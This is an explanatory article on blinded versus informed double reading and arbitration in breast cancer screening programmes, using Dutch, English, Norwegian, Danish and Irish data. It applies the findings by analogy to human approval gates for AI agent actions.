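# What second-reader radiology studies teach about human approval gates for agent actions

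## How double reading works, and what an approval gate is

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two or three years to find cancers while they are still small. The people who examine the mammograms are called readers. Most are radiologists, though in Britain trained radiographers also do the work. In many programmes two readers judge every woman's mammograms, which is called double reading. The programmes record both decisions and learn which women are later found to have cancer, so researchers can count how often the second reader catches something the first missed and how often the second reader agrees with the first.

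An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer through actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents have an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent before continuing. The person checks a choice the agent has already made, much as a second reader checks a mammogram that a colleague has already judged. There are decades of screening records on how well that kind of checking works, but controlled studies of approval gates are few and recent.

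### One mammogram, two readers

Norway's breast screening programme is a good example because *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) traced 487,118 women through every step of it. Two radiologists each look at the images and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the woman gets a normal result. If either gives a 2 or more, the two discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they cannot agree, they consult a third radiologist. At the recall appointment, staff take more images and, if the finding still looks suspicious, a tissue sample (a biopsy), which a pathologist checks for cancer.

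Most mammograms are settled by the two scores, without discussion. Both radiologists cleared about 437,000 of the Norwegian women. They disagreed about some 36,000, and both had doubts about another 14,000. Discussion cleared three in five of these cases and led to 19,780 recalls, 4.1% of everyone screened. Tests then found cancer in 3,024 of the women recalled.

Only about one in fifty disagreements ended in a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in six of the cases that both radiologists had flagged. But there were so many disagreements that they accounted for 697 cancers, 23% of the total, each of which one radiologist had scored as normal. The expected share in Britain is lower. The Royal College of Radiologists' audit template, *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, puts the cancers that only one reader catches at about 10% of those a centre finds.

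The value of these extra catches is debated. In Norway, the invasive cancers that only one radiologist had flagged were smaller than those both had flagged (a median of 11 mm, against 14 mm), and more of the cancers flagged by only one had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Finding a cancer that early may save a woman's life, but it may also mean treating her for something that would never have harmed her. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) raises this concern about the extra small, low-grade tumours that double reading finds.

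Programmes learn about their misses later, from interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds after readers passed the earlier screen as normal. The Norwegian researchers also include cancers that appeared more than six months after a recall had found nothing, and they counted 911 in total within two years. Both radiologists had passed 735 of these women, the discussion had dismissed 117, and 59 had been recalled with a negative result. An interval cancer does not prove that a reader made a mistake, since some tumours grow quickly and others do not show on the image. Martiniussen and colleagues cite published figures showing that radiologists can see the cancer in 20 to 25% of cases when they review the earlier mammograms knowing that one followed. In *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, England's programme asks services to review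 the images for every cancer that appears between screens, so that readers can learn from it.

Reading and reporting one digital mammogram takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the evidence review in the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). Readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, nearly all of which are normal.

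### Measuring what readers catch

Cooper and colleagues used the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014. The table gives their counts for the 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision. "Cancer" here means a cancer found through the screening or one that appeared within three years.

| | Cancer | No recorded cancer | Total |
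|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalled | 3,399 | 11,750 | 15,149 |
| Not recalled | 724 | 366,617 | 367,341 |
| Total | 4,123 | 378,367 | 382,490 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the readers catch, here 3,399 of 4,123, or 82.4%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that they let through, here 366,617 of 378,367, or 96.9%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalls that turn out to be cancer, here 3,399 of 15,149, or 22.4%.

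Two conventions affect these figures. In 44 of the 3,399 hits, the tests after recall found nothing and the cancer appeared later. Cooper and colleagues count these recalls as correct in this table but leave the women out elsewhere, which gives a positive predictive value of 22.1%. The narrower count is closer to the official English measure in the programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024), which is the proportion of women sent for assessment whose final outcome is breast cancer. The researchers also treat women with no follow-up data as free of cancer, so the true number of misses could be higher than 724.

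About one in 93 of the screened women in this table had cancer, so a reader who passed every mammogram without looking at it would be right 98.9% of the time and catch no cancers. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless for judging a reader. The readers correctly passed 97% of healthy women, but there were so many healthy women that false alarms still outnumbered detected cancers by more than three to one. The same arithmetic applies to any check on rare events, including dangerous actions by an agent.

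### Blinded, informed and "independent"

A blinded second reader gives their decision without seeing the first reader's, while an informed one can see it first. Blinding is meant to prevent anchoring, where seeing an answer pulls a person's judgement towards it.

In the English centres, a software setting determined whether the second reader was blinded. With blinding on, the second reader's screen showed only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The first reader chose the setting, but the second reader could change it during the session. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system in Scotland, in which the second reader starts out blinded but may look up the first reader's opinion and identity.

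Studies of double reading use the word "independent" loosely. Cooper and colleagues write that two expert readers assessed the mammograms "independently", yet the second reader was blinded for only 34.2% of the women. For the rest, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. In 2019, the experts behind the European guidelines noted that one of the studies they relied on had independent readings without true blinding. A paper that reports independent double reading may therefore describe either blinded or unblinded reading, and the only way to tell is from its account of what the second reader could see.

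Most programmes send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. Some authors use "arbitration" only for the third reader and call a group discussion "consensus". Of the 46 English centres in the trial that supplied the records, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. To reduce recalls, some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall. In Scotland the arbiter sees both earlier opinions, so the arbiter is also an informed reader. A programme can also skip arbitration and recall every woman whom either reader flags, but this causes more false alarms.

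### Who reads twice, and what Europe advises

Double reading is common in Europe and Australia but uncommon in the Americas. Zhang, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *CanScreen5, a global repository for breast, cervical and colorectal cancer screening programs*, collected reports from health ministries and programme managers and found that 23 of the 34 breast programmes in high-income countries (67.6%) double read all mammograms. Their European Union data date from 2016. In the United States one reader is the norm, and in Canada only certain clinics use two.

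Countries that use two readers differ on whether the second can see the first's assessment. *Long-Term Risk of Breast Cancer after Diagnosis of Benign Breast Disease* describes Spain's standard procedure as blinded reading followed by consensus or arbitration. *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management* covers a screening region in the south of the Netherlands that switched from informed to blinded second readers in 2015. Of the 43 English centres in the Cooper data, 23 mostly used informed second readers, 14 mostly used blinded ones and 6 mixed the two. *VAI-B*, a paper on a platform for testing AI on mammograms, describes Swedish radiologists as reading "independently" and holding a consensus discussion if either flags a case.

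European guidance does little to settle whether double reading should be blinded. In the text current in July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour double reading, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements, over single reading. This recommendation is conditional and based on moderate-certainty evidence. The screening recommendations do not mention blinding. Older European guidance did recommend blinding, as Cooper and colleagues point out, but in 2019 the guideline group asked for formal blinding only in research, to improve the quality of the evidence.

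The evidence for double reading is thin for such a widespread practice. Pooling three studies, the European Commission's experts estimated sensitivity at 83% with two readers and 75% with one, or about one more cancer caught per 1,000 women. They estimated ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 women in those studies but about four more per 1,000 in another set of four, with wide margins of error around both. Nearly all the studies used X-ray film, which digital images have since replaced. When the experts voted on the size of the benefit, ten called it small and nine called it moderate. They also thought double reading helps most where readers have less experience. A second reader therefore probably catches a few more cancers, but the effect on false alarms is unsettled.

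### The approval gate

A permission prompt is an approval gate for one action. Suppose somebody asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a folder of old log files and proposes a shell command (a line of text that the computer will execute) to delete it. The software around the agent holds the command back and shows it to the person, often with a short explanation from the agent of what the command is for. The command runs only if the person approves it; otherwise, the agent has to stop or try something else.

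Plan approval is an approval gate for a whole course of action. Before it changes anything, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, such as deleting the old logs, compressing the rest and restarting the service. The person accepts the plan, rejects it or asks for changes, so one decision covers many actions. The two kinds of gate expose different mistakes. If the log folder also holds the only copy of last year's invoices, a permission prompt at least shows the person the exact folder name, while a plan with the line "delete old logs" does not. But someone who sees only single commands may approve each of them without noticing that together they do something nobody asked for.

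In screening terms, the agent is the first reader, because it has examined the situation and judged the action acceptable. The person is an informed second reader, who sees the agent's answer, and usually its reasons, before forming a view. Refusing an action corresponds to recalling a woman. Sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that the person stops, specificity is the share of harmless actions that the person approves, and positive predictive value is the share of stopped actions that were harmful. A harmful action that the person approves, and whose damage is discovered only later, corresponds to an interval cancer.

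The match is loose in places, if only because an agent argues for its proposal, while a first reader may leave only a verdict. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, a guide to lowering the rate of abnormal results, notes that a second reader who reviews only normal screens tends to add recalls, while one who reviews only abnormal screens tends to remove them. An approver is like the reader who sees only normal screens. Every proposal arrives with the agent's implicit verdict that it is fine to proceed, so the approver can add a stop but has no false alarms to remove. Anchoring on that verdict would therefore make the approver more likely to let things through, and the most relevant screening cases are those in which the first reader saw nothing wrong. The questions for the records and experiments are when a person who already knows the first answer still makes an independent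 judgement, and whether hiding that answer helps them catch more.

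## Dutch screening: a second reader with and without the first reader's decision

From July 2009 to July 2011, a screening region in the south of the Netherlands alternated monthly between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader (blinded reading) and showing it (non-blinded reading). *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compares the results for 87,487 digital mammograms. The region recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed, without discussion or a third reader. The researchers followed the women for two years, collecting hospital reports on those recalled and tracing interval cancers.

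| | Blinded months | Informed months | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mammograms | 44,491 | 42,996 | |
| Sensitivity of the pair | 83% | 76% | 0.01 |
| Recall rate | 3.3% | 2.8% | <0.001 |
| False alarms, as a share of all mammograms | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 7.4 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% | 0.51 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if blinding had no effect. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, blinded pairs were more sensitive and raised more false alarms, but the difference in the number of cancers found could be due to chance.

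Sensitivity differed significantly between blinded and informed months, but the detection rate did not. The detection rate depends partly on how many of the screened women had cancer, which varies by chance between groups. Sensitivity is calculated only among women with cancer, including those whose cancer was missed. Blinded pairs found more cancers, and the published figures imply that they also missed fewer, with about 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms in blinded months and 2.1 in informed months. The estimated gain in sensitivity is imprecise. The rounded rates imply that about 330 of 400 cancers were caught in blinded months and 280 of 370 in informed months, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 1 to 13 percentage points.

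Some of the gain may also come from how researchers count misses. A slow-growing tumour counts as a success when a blinded pair finds it, but if an informed pair overlooks a similar one and it causes no symptoms for two years, researchers don't count it as an interval cancer. This makes the informed pair's sensitivity look better than it was.

Because the region recalled every disagreement, a second reader could add a recall but could not cancel one, so going along with a colleague's recall did not change the outcome. If first readers worked the same way in both kinds of month, the whole effect therefore came from informed second readers recalling fewer of the mammograms that the first reader had passed. The same team later found that disagreements accounted for 57% of recalls in blinded months and 29% in informed ones. In English records, however, second readers followed a colleague's recalls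 rather than their passes.

Blinding also led to about 3.5 extra false alarms for every 1,000 women, since there were 4.4 more recalls but 0.9 more cancers found. That is roughly four extra false alarms for each extra cancer, but the ratio is rough because the difference in cancers found is so uncertain.

Some of the extra recalls led to biopsies. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, counted the needle biopsies that followed the same mammograms. Doctors performed 7.5 ultrasound-guided biopsies per 1,000 mammograms after blinded reading and 6.0 after informed reading. For X-ray-guided biopsies, the rates were 8.1 and 6.6. Most of the additional biopsies after blinded reading were in women who turned out not to have cancer. In these women, the rates after blinded and informed reading were 2.6 and 1.4 for ultrasound-guided biopsies,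 and 5.9 and 4.7 for X-ray-guided biopsies. Blinded reading therefore led to 2.4 more biopsies per 1,000 mammograms in women without cancer, or nearly three for each extra cancer found.

### What alternating by month controls for

The design's main strength is that it separates the effect of blinding from changes over time. The region was replacing film with digital mammography during 2009 and 2010, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, a later paper on the same region. If the region had used informed readers in the first year and blinded readers in the second, nobody could have separated the effect of blinding from that of growing experience with digital images. Alternating the two spread that experience over both groups. It also kept the comparison within one region, whereas hospitals that choose blinding may differ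 from those that do not in staff, equipment or willingness to recall.

Alternating months is still a weaker design than randomly assigning women to the two kinds of reading. Three of the region's four screening units were mobile, so different months could bring women from different towns, with different shares attending for the first time. Strict alternation also puts the same calendar months in the same group each year, because twelve is an even number. If holidays reduced staffing every August, a second year would not have balanced that out. The 87,487 mammograms also came from only about 25 months. If results varied from month to month for other reasons, a p-value calculated as if each woman's result were independent would be too small.

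The readers also knew which kind of month it was. First readers may have worked differently when they knew a colleague would see their decision, so the study measures the policy's effect on the pair. Habits from one month may have lasted into the next, which would make the measured difference too small. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study in the south of the Netherlands, reports that unblinded second readers tried not to look at the first reader's opinion before forming their own. If radiologists kept that habit, some of the "informed" readings were partly blinded, which would also shrink the measured difference.

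The results also depend on the rule for resolving disagreements, which has since changed. Under the current Dutch procedure, one of the two radiologists looks at the mammogram again, then either makes the final decision or calls in a third radiologist (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*).

### The arithmetic of a pair

When a programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, the sensitivity of the pair is

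pair sensitivity = s1 + (1 − s1) × c

Here s1 is the first reader's sensitivity, and c is the share of the cancers missed by the first reader that the second reader catches. Spotting a cancer that the first reader has already flagged adds nothing, so the second reader's value depends on c.

A second reader can be very good overall and still have a low c. Suppose the first reader catches 70 of 100 cancers. Anna, reading second, would catch 80, the same 70 plus 10 more. Ben would catch only 50, but 20 of them are among the 30 that the first reader missed. The pair finds 80 cancers with Anna and 90 with Ben. Although Anna is a much better reader overall, Ben is the better second reader for this colleague, provided he does not raise too many false alarms.

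If the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, c would equal the second reader's overall sensitivity, s2, and two readers who each caught 70% of cancers would together catch 91%. In practice their mistakes are correlated. Some cancers are harder to see than others, so a cancer missed by one reader is more likely than average to be missed by the other. Suppose half of all cancers are easy and half are hard, and any reader catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each reader still catches 70% overall, but eleven in twelve of the first reader's misses are hard cancers. The second reader therefore catches only 49% of the first reader's misses, and together they catch 85% of all cancers.

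That happens even if the readers never learn each other's decisions. Anchoring can lower c further. If seeing the first reader's "normal" makes the second miss a third of what they would otherwise have caught, c falls from 49% to 33% and the pair's sensitivity falls to 80%. Radiologists call repeating a colleague's mistake "alliterative error", a term that Cooper and colleagues trace to Smith's monograph on errors in radiology.

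The general formula is

c = s2 − k / (1 − s1)

where k measures how far the readers' successes overlap. It is the share of cancers that both catch, minus the share that both would catch if their mistakes were unrelated (s1 × s2). The greater the overlap, the less the second reader adds.

The first formula can also be used to estimate how much blinding may have affected the share of missed cancers that the Dutch second readers caught. Suppose the first readers caught 70% of cancers in both the blinded and the informed months. For the pairs to reach 83% and 76%, blinded second readers must have caught 43% of the cancers the first readers missed, and informed ones only 20%. If the first readers caught 65%, the figures would be 51% and 31%. A difference of seven percentage points in the pair's sensitivity can therefore come from a much larger difference in the share of missed cancers the second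 reader catches.

At an approval gate, only c matters, because the agent has already passed every harmful proposal it makes. A person who is good at recognising dangerous commands in general may do much worse on the ones the agent has passed, especially if both find the same kinds of danger hard to see.

### What blinded second readers added

A later study from the same Dutch region provides the numbers for the formula. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed up 99,013 mammograms from July 2013 to January 2015. Thirteen radiologists did the readings. Each mammogram had two blinded readings, and the region again recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed.

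| | First reader's recalls | Second reader's further recalls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |
| False alarms per cancer | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The second readers raised the number of cancers found by 13%. Each extra cancer came with 6.5 extra false alarms, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first readers found. Of the women whom only the second reader recalled, 69% needed further images but no biopsy, compared with 59% of those whom the first reader recalled, so many of these false alarms were fairly quick to resolve. The extra cancers tended to be less aggressive. Of the invasive ones, 59% had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first readers found, so some may never have caused harm.

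Calculating c also requires the number of cancers that both readers missed. There were 168, of which 162 were interval cancers and six were found in a separate check of mammograms that a radiographer had marked as suspicious. Adding the 82 that only the second readers caught, the first readers missed 250 of 866 cancers. The second readers therefore caught 82 of 250, so c was 33%. The formula then gives 71% + 29% × 33%, or 81% for the pair.

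The second readers did far better on cancers that the first readers had found. Coolen, Lameijer and colleagues (2019), in *Characteristics of screen-detected cancers following concordant or discordant recalls*, report that the readers agreed on 2,543 of the same recalls, 23.5% of which were cancer, and disagreed on 997, 10.0% of which were cancer. So both readers flagged about 598 cancers, and only one reader flagged another 100. The second readers therefore caught about 680 of the 866 cancers, or 79%, including 97% of those the first readers had found and 33% of those the first readers had missed. If the two readers' mistakes had been unrelated, the pair would have caught 94% of the cancers instead of 81%.

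Part of that gap comes from cancers that no reader could have caught. Gommers cites studies in which radiologists, looking back, could see between 17% and 58% of interval cancers on the earlier images. If those proportions applied here, leaving out the invisible cancers would raise c to between 45% and 71%, but it would also raise the second readers' overall sensitivity to between 85% and 93%. So even among visible cancers, those the first reader missed were harder for the second reader to catch.

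The readers' mistakes may also have had a common source. Neither radiologist knew the other's decision, but both could see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman. If the radiographer saw nothing wrong, both radiologists could have been less suspicious of the mammogram. Two reviewers who can't see each other's decisions are still not independent if both have seen the same third opinion.

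The second readers alone caught 82 cancers, while the first readers alone caught only about 18. If the same radiologists had taken both roles at random, those numbers should have been similar. More experienced radiologists may have read second more often, or first readers may have been less careful because they knew someone would check their work. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without the "safety net" of a second reader. If so, a radiologist working alone would have found some of the 82 cancers.

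### Choosing a reader who makes different mistakes

Danish records show a similar overlap. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) studied 54,808 women in the region around Copenhagen, where two radiologists recorded their own decisions before discussing any disagreement. The first readers caught 65.6% of cancers and the second readers 61.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, at least one reader would have flagged 87% of the cancers, but the study's counts imply a true share of at most 75%. After discussion, the programme's sensitivity was 72.0%, and it had caught only 46 of the 199 cancers that the first readers missed. The Danish researchers call the readings independent but don't specify whether second readers could see the first readers' decisions, so anchoring may account for some of the overlap.

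The earlier study by Duijm and colleagues suggests that a different kind of reader can help catch what the first reader misses. Between 2003 and 2006, two radiographers read each of 106,093 film mammograms right after the examination, and two radiologists then read them without knowing the radiographers' opinion. The first radiologist missed about 278 of 770 cancers. The second radiologist flagged 38 of these, or 14%, while the two radiographers, who had less training in reading mammograms, flagged 87, or 31%.

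Part of the radiographers' advantage came from a lower threshold for recall. Acting on all their suspicions would have caused nearly eight false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with about three for the second radiologist. There were also two radiographers and only one second radiologist. The study cannot separate the effects of the lower threshold and the extra reader from the possibility that radiographers make different mistakes from radiologists.

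The radiologists also differed in how much they added as second readers. Two of the eight, both breast specialists, found 25 of the 37 extra cancers credited to second readers once the radiologists had discussed their disagreements. A programme that measures only the average benefit of a second reader may therefore rely on a few people for most of that benefit without anyone noticing.

Predicting which readers will work well together is harder. Gommers and colleagues used 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway to compare random pairs of radiologists with pairs whose past performance was similar or opposite, measured by how many cancers each reader detected and how many mammograms each flagged. None of the six pairing strategies did significantly better or worse than random pairing. In Norway, for example, pairs formed by these strategies found between 6.1 and 6.8 cancers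 per 1,000 examinations, and random pairs found 6.3.

Pairing can still matter. Gommers describes a laboratory study of 12 radiologists in which the best set of pairs was more accurate than single readers, while the worst set was not significantly more sensitive. Two readers with the same detection rate may miss the same cancers or entirely different ones, because the rate counts only how many cancers each reader finds. To choose a good second reader, a programme would need to test candidates on cases that the first reader got wrong.

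## What happens when two readers disagree

A second reader who makes different mistakes from the first will disagree with the first more often. Each extra cancer the second reader catches starts as a disagreement, and the programme's rule for settling disagreements determines whether the woman is recalled.

### Four rules

A programme can recall a woman if either reader wants to, or only if both do. It can also ask a third reader or a group to look at the case again and decide. One formula covers all four rules:

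pair sensitivity = B + D × a

The share of cancers that a programme recalls is B + aD, where B is the share that both readers flag, D is the share that only one flags, and a is the fraction of those one-reader cancers that the programme recalls. The value of a is 1 if one reader's flag is enough for recall, 0 if both readers must agree, and somewhere in between if a third reader or a group decides. The same formula gives the false alarm rate when applied to healthy women, so an ideal arbiter would have an a of 1 for cancers and 0 for healthy women.

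The 99,013 blinded Dutch readings that Coolen and colleagues followed up show how far apart the two extremes are.

| Who must want the recall | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Either reader | 3,540 | 698 | 2,842 |
| The first reader, working alone | 2,928 | 616 | 2,312 |
| Both readers | 2,543 | 598 | 1,945 |

Requiring both readers to flag a case would have found fewer cancers than the first reader found alone, because the second reader could only veto the first reader's flags. Accepting a flag from either reader instead finds 100 more cancers and produces about 900 more false alarms than requiring both.

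*Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) summarises a comparison by Blanks and colleagues of 87 British screening units, which did not all use the same rules in 1996 and 1997. Among women who had attended before, units that required both readers to agree recalled 3.1%, and units with arbitration recalled 4.0%. Relative to the number expected, the units with arbitration found 12% more invasive cancers, and 18% more of those under 15 mm. The units chose their own rules, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

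### Agreed recalls in the Dutch region

The Dutch region that alternated months of blinded and informed reading recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Its researchers later analyzed 84,927 of those mammograms, separating the recalls that only one reader wanted from those that both wanted.

| | Blinded months | Informed months |
|---|---:|---:|
| All recalls | 1,452 | 1,188 |
| Only one reader wanted the recall | 830 | 346 |
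| Both readers wanted the recall | 622 | 842 |

The recall rates imply about 42,500 mammograms in each kind of month, so the counts are comparable. The number of agreed recalls rose by 220 when second readers were informed. It would have stayed the same if those readers had only become less willing to add recalls of their own.

If the first readers flagged equally many women in both kinds of month, then, on balance, informed second readers backed 220 recalls that blinded readers would have rejected and left out 264 that blinded readers would have added. They followed the first reader about equally often whether that reader had flagged the woman or not. Only the 264 omissions affected which women the region recalled.

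A reader who knows where a colleague saw something may look harder at that spot and find it suspicious too, so backing a colleague's recall is not always deference. The amount of disagreement also varies for reasons unrelated to blinding. In the same region in 2013 to 2015, when all reading was blinded, disagreements made up only 28% of recalls, about the same as in the earlier informed months. That change over time cannot explain the difference between the blinded and informed months that alternated within the same two years, but it means a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that second readers are copying.

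A second reader's copying of the first reader's recall matters more in programmes that send only disagreements to arbitration. As Cooper and colleagues point out, copying turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the case bypasses the arbiter. Some programmes prevent this by reviewing every recall. Of five British screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, two arbitrated all recalls in 2015 and 2016 and three arbitrated only disagreements. Norway's discussions also cover agreed recalls, and the counts in Martiniussen and colleagues imply that 23% of the women whom both radiologists had flagged were cleared at this stage.

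### What a third reader would have changed

The Dutch researchers then asked a third radiologist to judge each disagreement. According to Hackney and colleagues, the researchers assigned the cases at random, and the third readers had the woman's earlier mammograms but did not know whether she had turned out to have cancer. Their decisions did not affect the women, who had all already been recalled. That makes the exercise somewhat artificial, but it let the researchers see which "no recall" decisions would have missed a cancer.

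| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blinded, all disagreements recalled | 3.4% | 83.2% | 7.5 | 22.3% |
| Blinded, third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% | 6.8 | 31.2% |
| Informed, all disagreements recalled | 2.8% | 76.0% | 6.6 | 23.2% |
| Informed, third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% | 6.3 | 27.5% |

With blinded reading, the third reader would have lowered sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0% (p = 0.013), the same level that informed pairs reached without arbitration. Blinding had raised sensitivity by producing more disagreements, some of them over cancers. The third reader would have decided those cases and dismissed enough of the cancers to cancel the gain. The loss with informed reading was smaller, since informed pairs disagreed less often, and could be due to chance (p = 0.31).

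Based on the percentages, third readers would have cleared about 500 of the 830 blinded disagreements, including about 28 cancers. For each cancer they dismissed, they would have spared about 17 women a false alarm.

Blinded pairs with a third reader were as sensitive as informed pairs whose disagreements all led to recall, but raised about six fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. Arbitration had changed the benefit of blinding from finding more cancers to avoiding false alarms. If both kinds of pair had used a third reader, the blinded pairs would have been about three percentage points more sensitive, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

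A more selective rule would have missed fewer cancers. *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, by Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, examines the effect of having the third reader judge only the weakest suspicions, those in category 0 of BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms. Dutch readers use this category for findings that need more images but carry a cancer risk of only about 7%. Restricting arbitration to these cases would have cut the recall rate under blinded reading from 3.4% to 2.8% and sensitivity from 83.2% to 81.2%.

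That loss was not statistically significant, but it involved only about eight cancers, too few for the study to rule out a real effect. The third reader would have avoided about 30 false alarms for each of those cancers. By subtraction, the third reader would have dismissed the other 20 or so cancers in disagreements over stronger suspicions, avoiding only about 12 false alarms for each. Arbitration therefore did the most harm when it overruled a reader who was fairly confident of having seen something.

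The Dutch researchers advised against arbitration after blinded reading because it reduced sensitivity. The programme introduced it anyway in 2015, according to *The Impact of Preoperative Breast MRI on Surgical Margin Status*.

### Arbitration in England and Ireland

English records show how many recalls arbitration can remove in routine use. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, covers 805,206 women screened in one year at 33 centres. Eleven of the centres used a third reader and 22 used a group, and 12 blinded the second reader, according to Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*

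| | Women recalled | Share of all women |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reader's recalls alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader's recalls | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Recalls after arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

Arbitration removed a third of the recalls that one or both readers had wanted. The centres recalled fewer women than the first readers alone would have, and still found 627 cancers that the first readers had passed as normal, 8.9% of all 7,055. On these figures, two readers and an arbiter find more cancers than one reader while recalling fewer women.

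The comparison makes arbitration look better than it was, though, because the 7,055 cancers include only those the centres found after arbitration. If a first reader flagged a woman with cancer and the arbiter cleared her, the total omits her cancer, although a first reader working alone would have recalled her. The English figures show how many false alarms arbitration could prevent, but not how many cancers arbiters dismissed.

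An Irish centre counted some of the cancers in women its review panel had cleared. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the other's decision. When they disagreed, a panel of three to five radiologists, usually including one or both of the original readers, discussed the case and recalled the woman if any member still wanted to. *Arbitration and Consensus in a National Breast Screening Program* (Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues, 2007) reports on 128,569 screenings between 2000 and 2005. The readers disagreed on 1,351 of them, about 1%. The panel recalled 617 of these women, 72 of whom had cancer, and cleared 734, nine of whom were later diagnosed with cancer.

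Recalling all 1,351 would have raised the recall rate from 4.4% to 5% and the number of cancers found from 7.46 to 7.53 per 1,000. Each extra cancer found would have come with about 80 extra false alarms, nearly five times the Dutch ratio.

The results changed little after the centre moved to digital mammography. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that the centre's readers disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings between 2010 and 2014, and that the panel recalled 40% of these women. The recalls led to 108 cancer diagnoses, 9.4% of all the cancers the centre found. A unit in Northern Ireland had similar results in 2021 and 2022. Its readers disagreed in 815 cases, and the unit recalled the women in 312 of them and found 40 cancers (Robinson and Johnston, 2024, *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*).

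### A third reader or a group

Many British centres prefer a group to a single arbiter, partly because they expect a group to miss fewer cancers. Hackney and colleagues found no evidence for this in 26 studies, and they found no study that compared the two directly. They found other reasons to choose a group, such as the chance for readers to learn from one another's cases.

Discussion also has known weaknesses. A dominant member can overrule the others, and people may shift towards what they think the group wants to hear. A panel member may also face several colleagues' opinions, rather than the single opinion an informed second reader faces.

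A panel can avoid this by voting before anyone speaks. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, tested a version of this method on 65,779 screenings. The two original readers first discussed their 332 disagreements and settled 149. The other 183 went to three new radiologists, who knew that the readers had disagreed but not how their fellow panellists had voted. A woman was recalled if at least one panellist voted for it. The panel recalled 89 women, 20 of whom had cancer, and cleared 94, three of whom had cancer at the same spot at their next screening two years later.

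Combining separate votes also worked well in a laboratory study by Wolf and colleagues, which Hackney and colleagues describe. The researchers randomly grouped the decisions of 101 radiologists, who had not discussed the 182 test cases with each other, and applied voting rules such as a simple majority. Larger groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, with little gain beyond nine members. Few programmes could afford nine readers per mammogram, but small groups also did better than single readers. The votes had no consequences for patients, so the study cannot show how the same radiologists would vote in a clinic.

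### Cancers that arbiters dismissed

Several programmes have followed up the women whom a third reader or group cleared. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'* gives the later Irish figures. The British figures come from audits at two hospitals. Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) checked the next screening round in Shrewsbury (*Does arbitration work?*). Hiscock and Hurst (2008) checked cancers that appeared between rounds in Norwich (*Consensus approach to discrepancies arising from independent double reading of screening mammograms*).

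| | Women cleared | Later cancers | What the researchers counted |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Norway, 2006–2017 | 30,242 | 394 (1.3%) | Interval cancers and cancers at the next screening |
| Ireland, 2000–2005 | 734 | 9 (1.2%) | Cancers diagnosed later |
| Ireland, 2010–2014 | about 1,540 | 20 (1.3%) | Interval cancers, and cancers at the original site at a later screening |
| Shrewsbury, 2015–2017 | 829 | 11 (1.3%) | Cancers in the same breast at the next screening |
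| Norwich, six years | 2,264 | 3 (0.1%) | Interval cancers at the site the group had discussed |

The Norwich figure is probably so low because the audit left out cancers found at the next screening. In Norway, 277 of the 394 cancers were found at the next screening and 117 between screenings. A programme that judges its arbiters by interval cancers alone would therefore overlook about 70% of the cancers that follow a dismissal.

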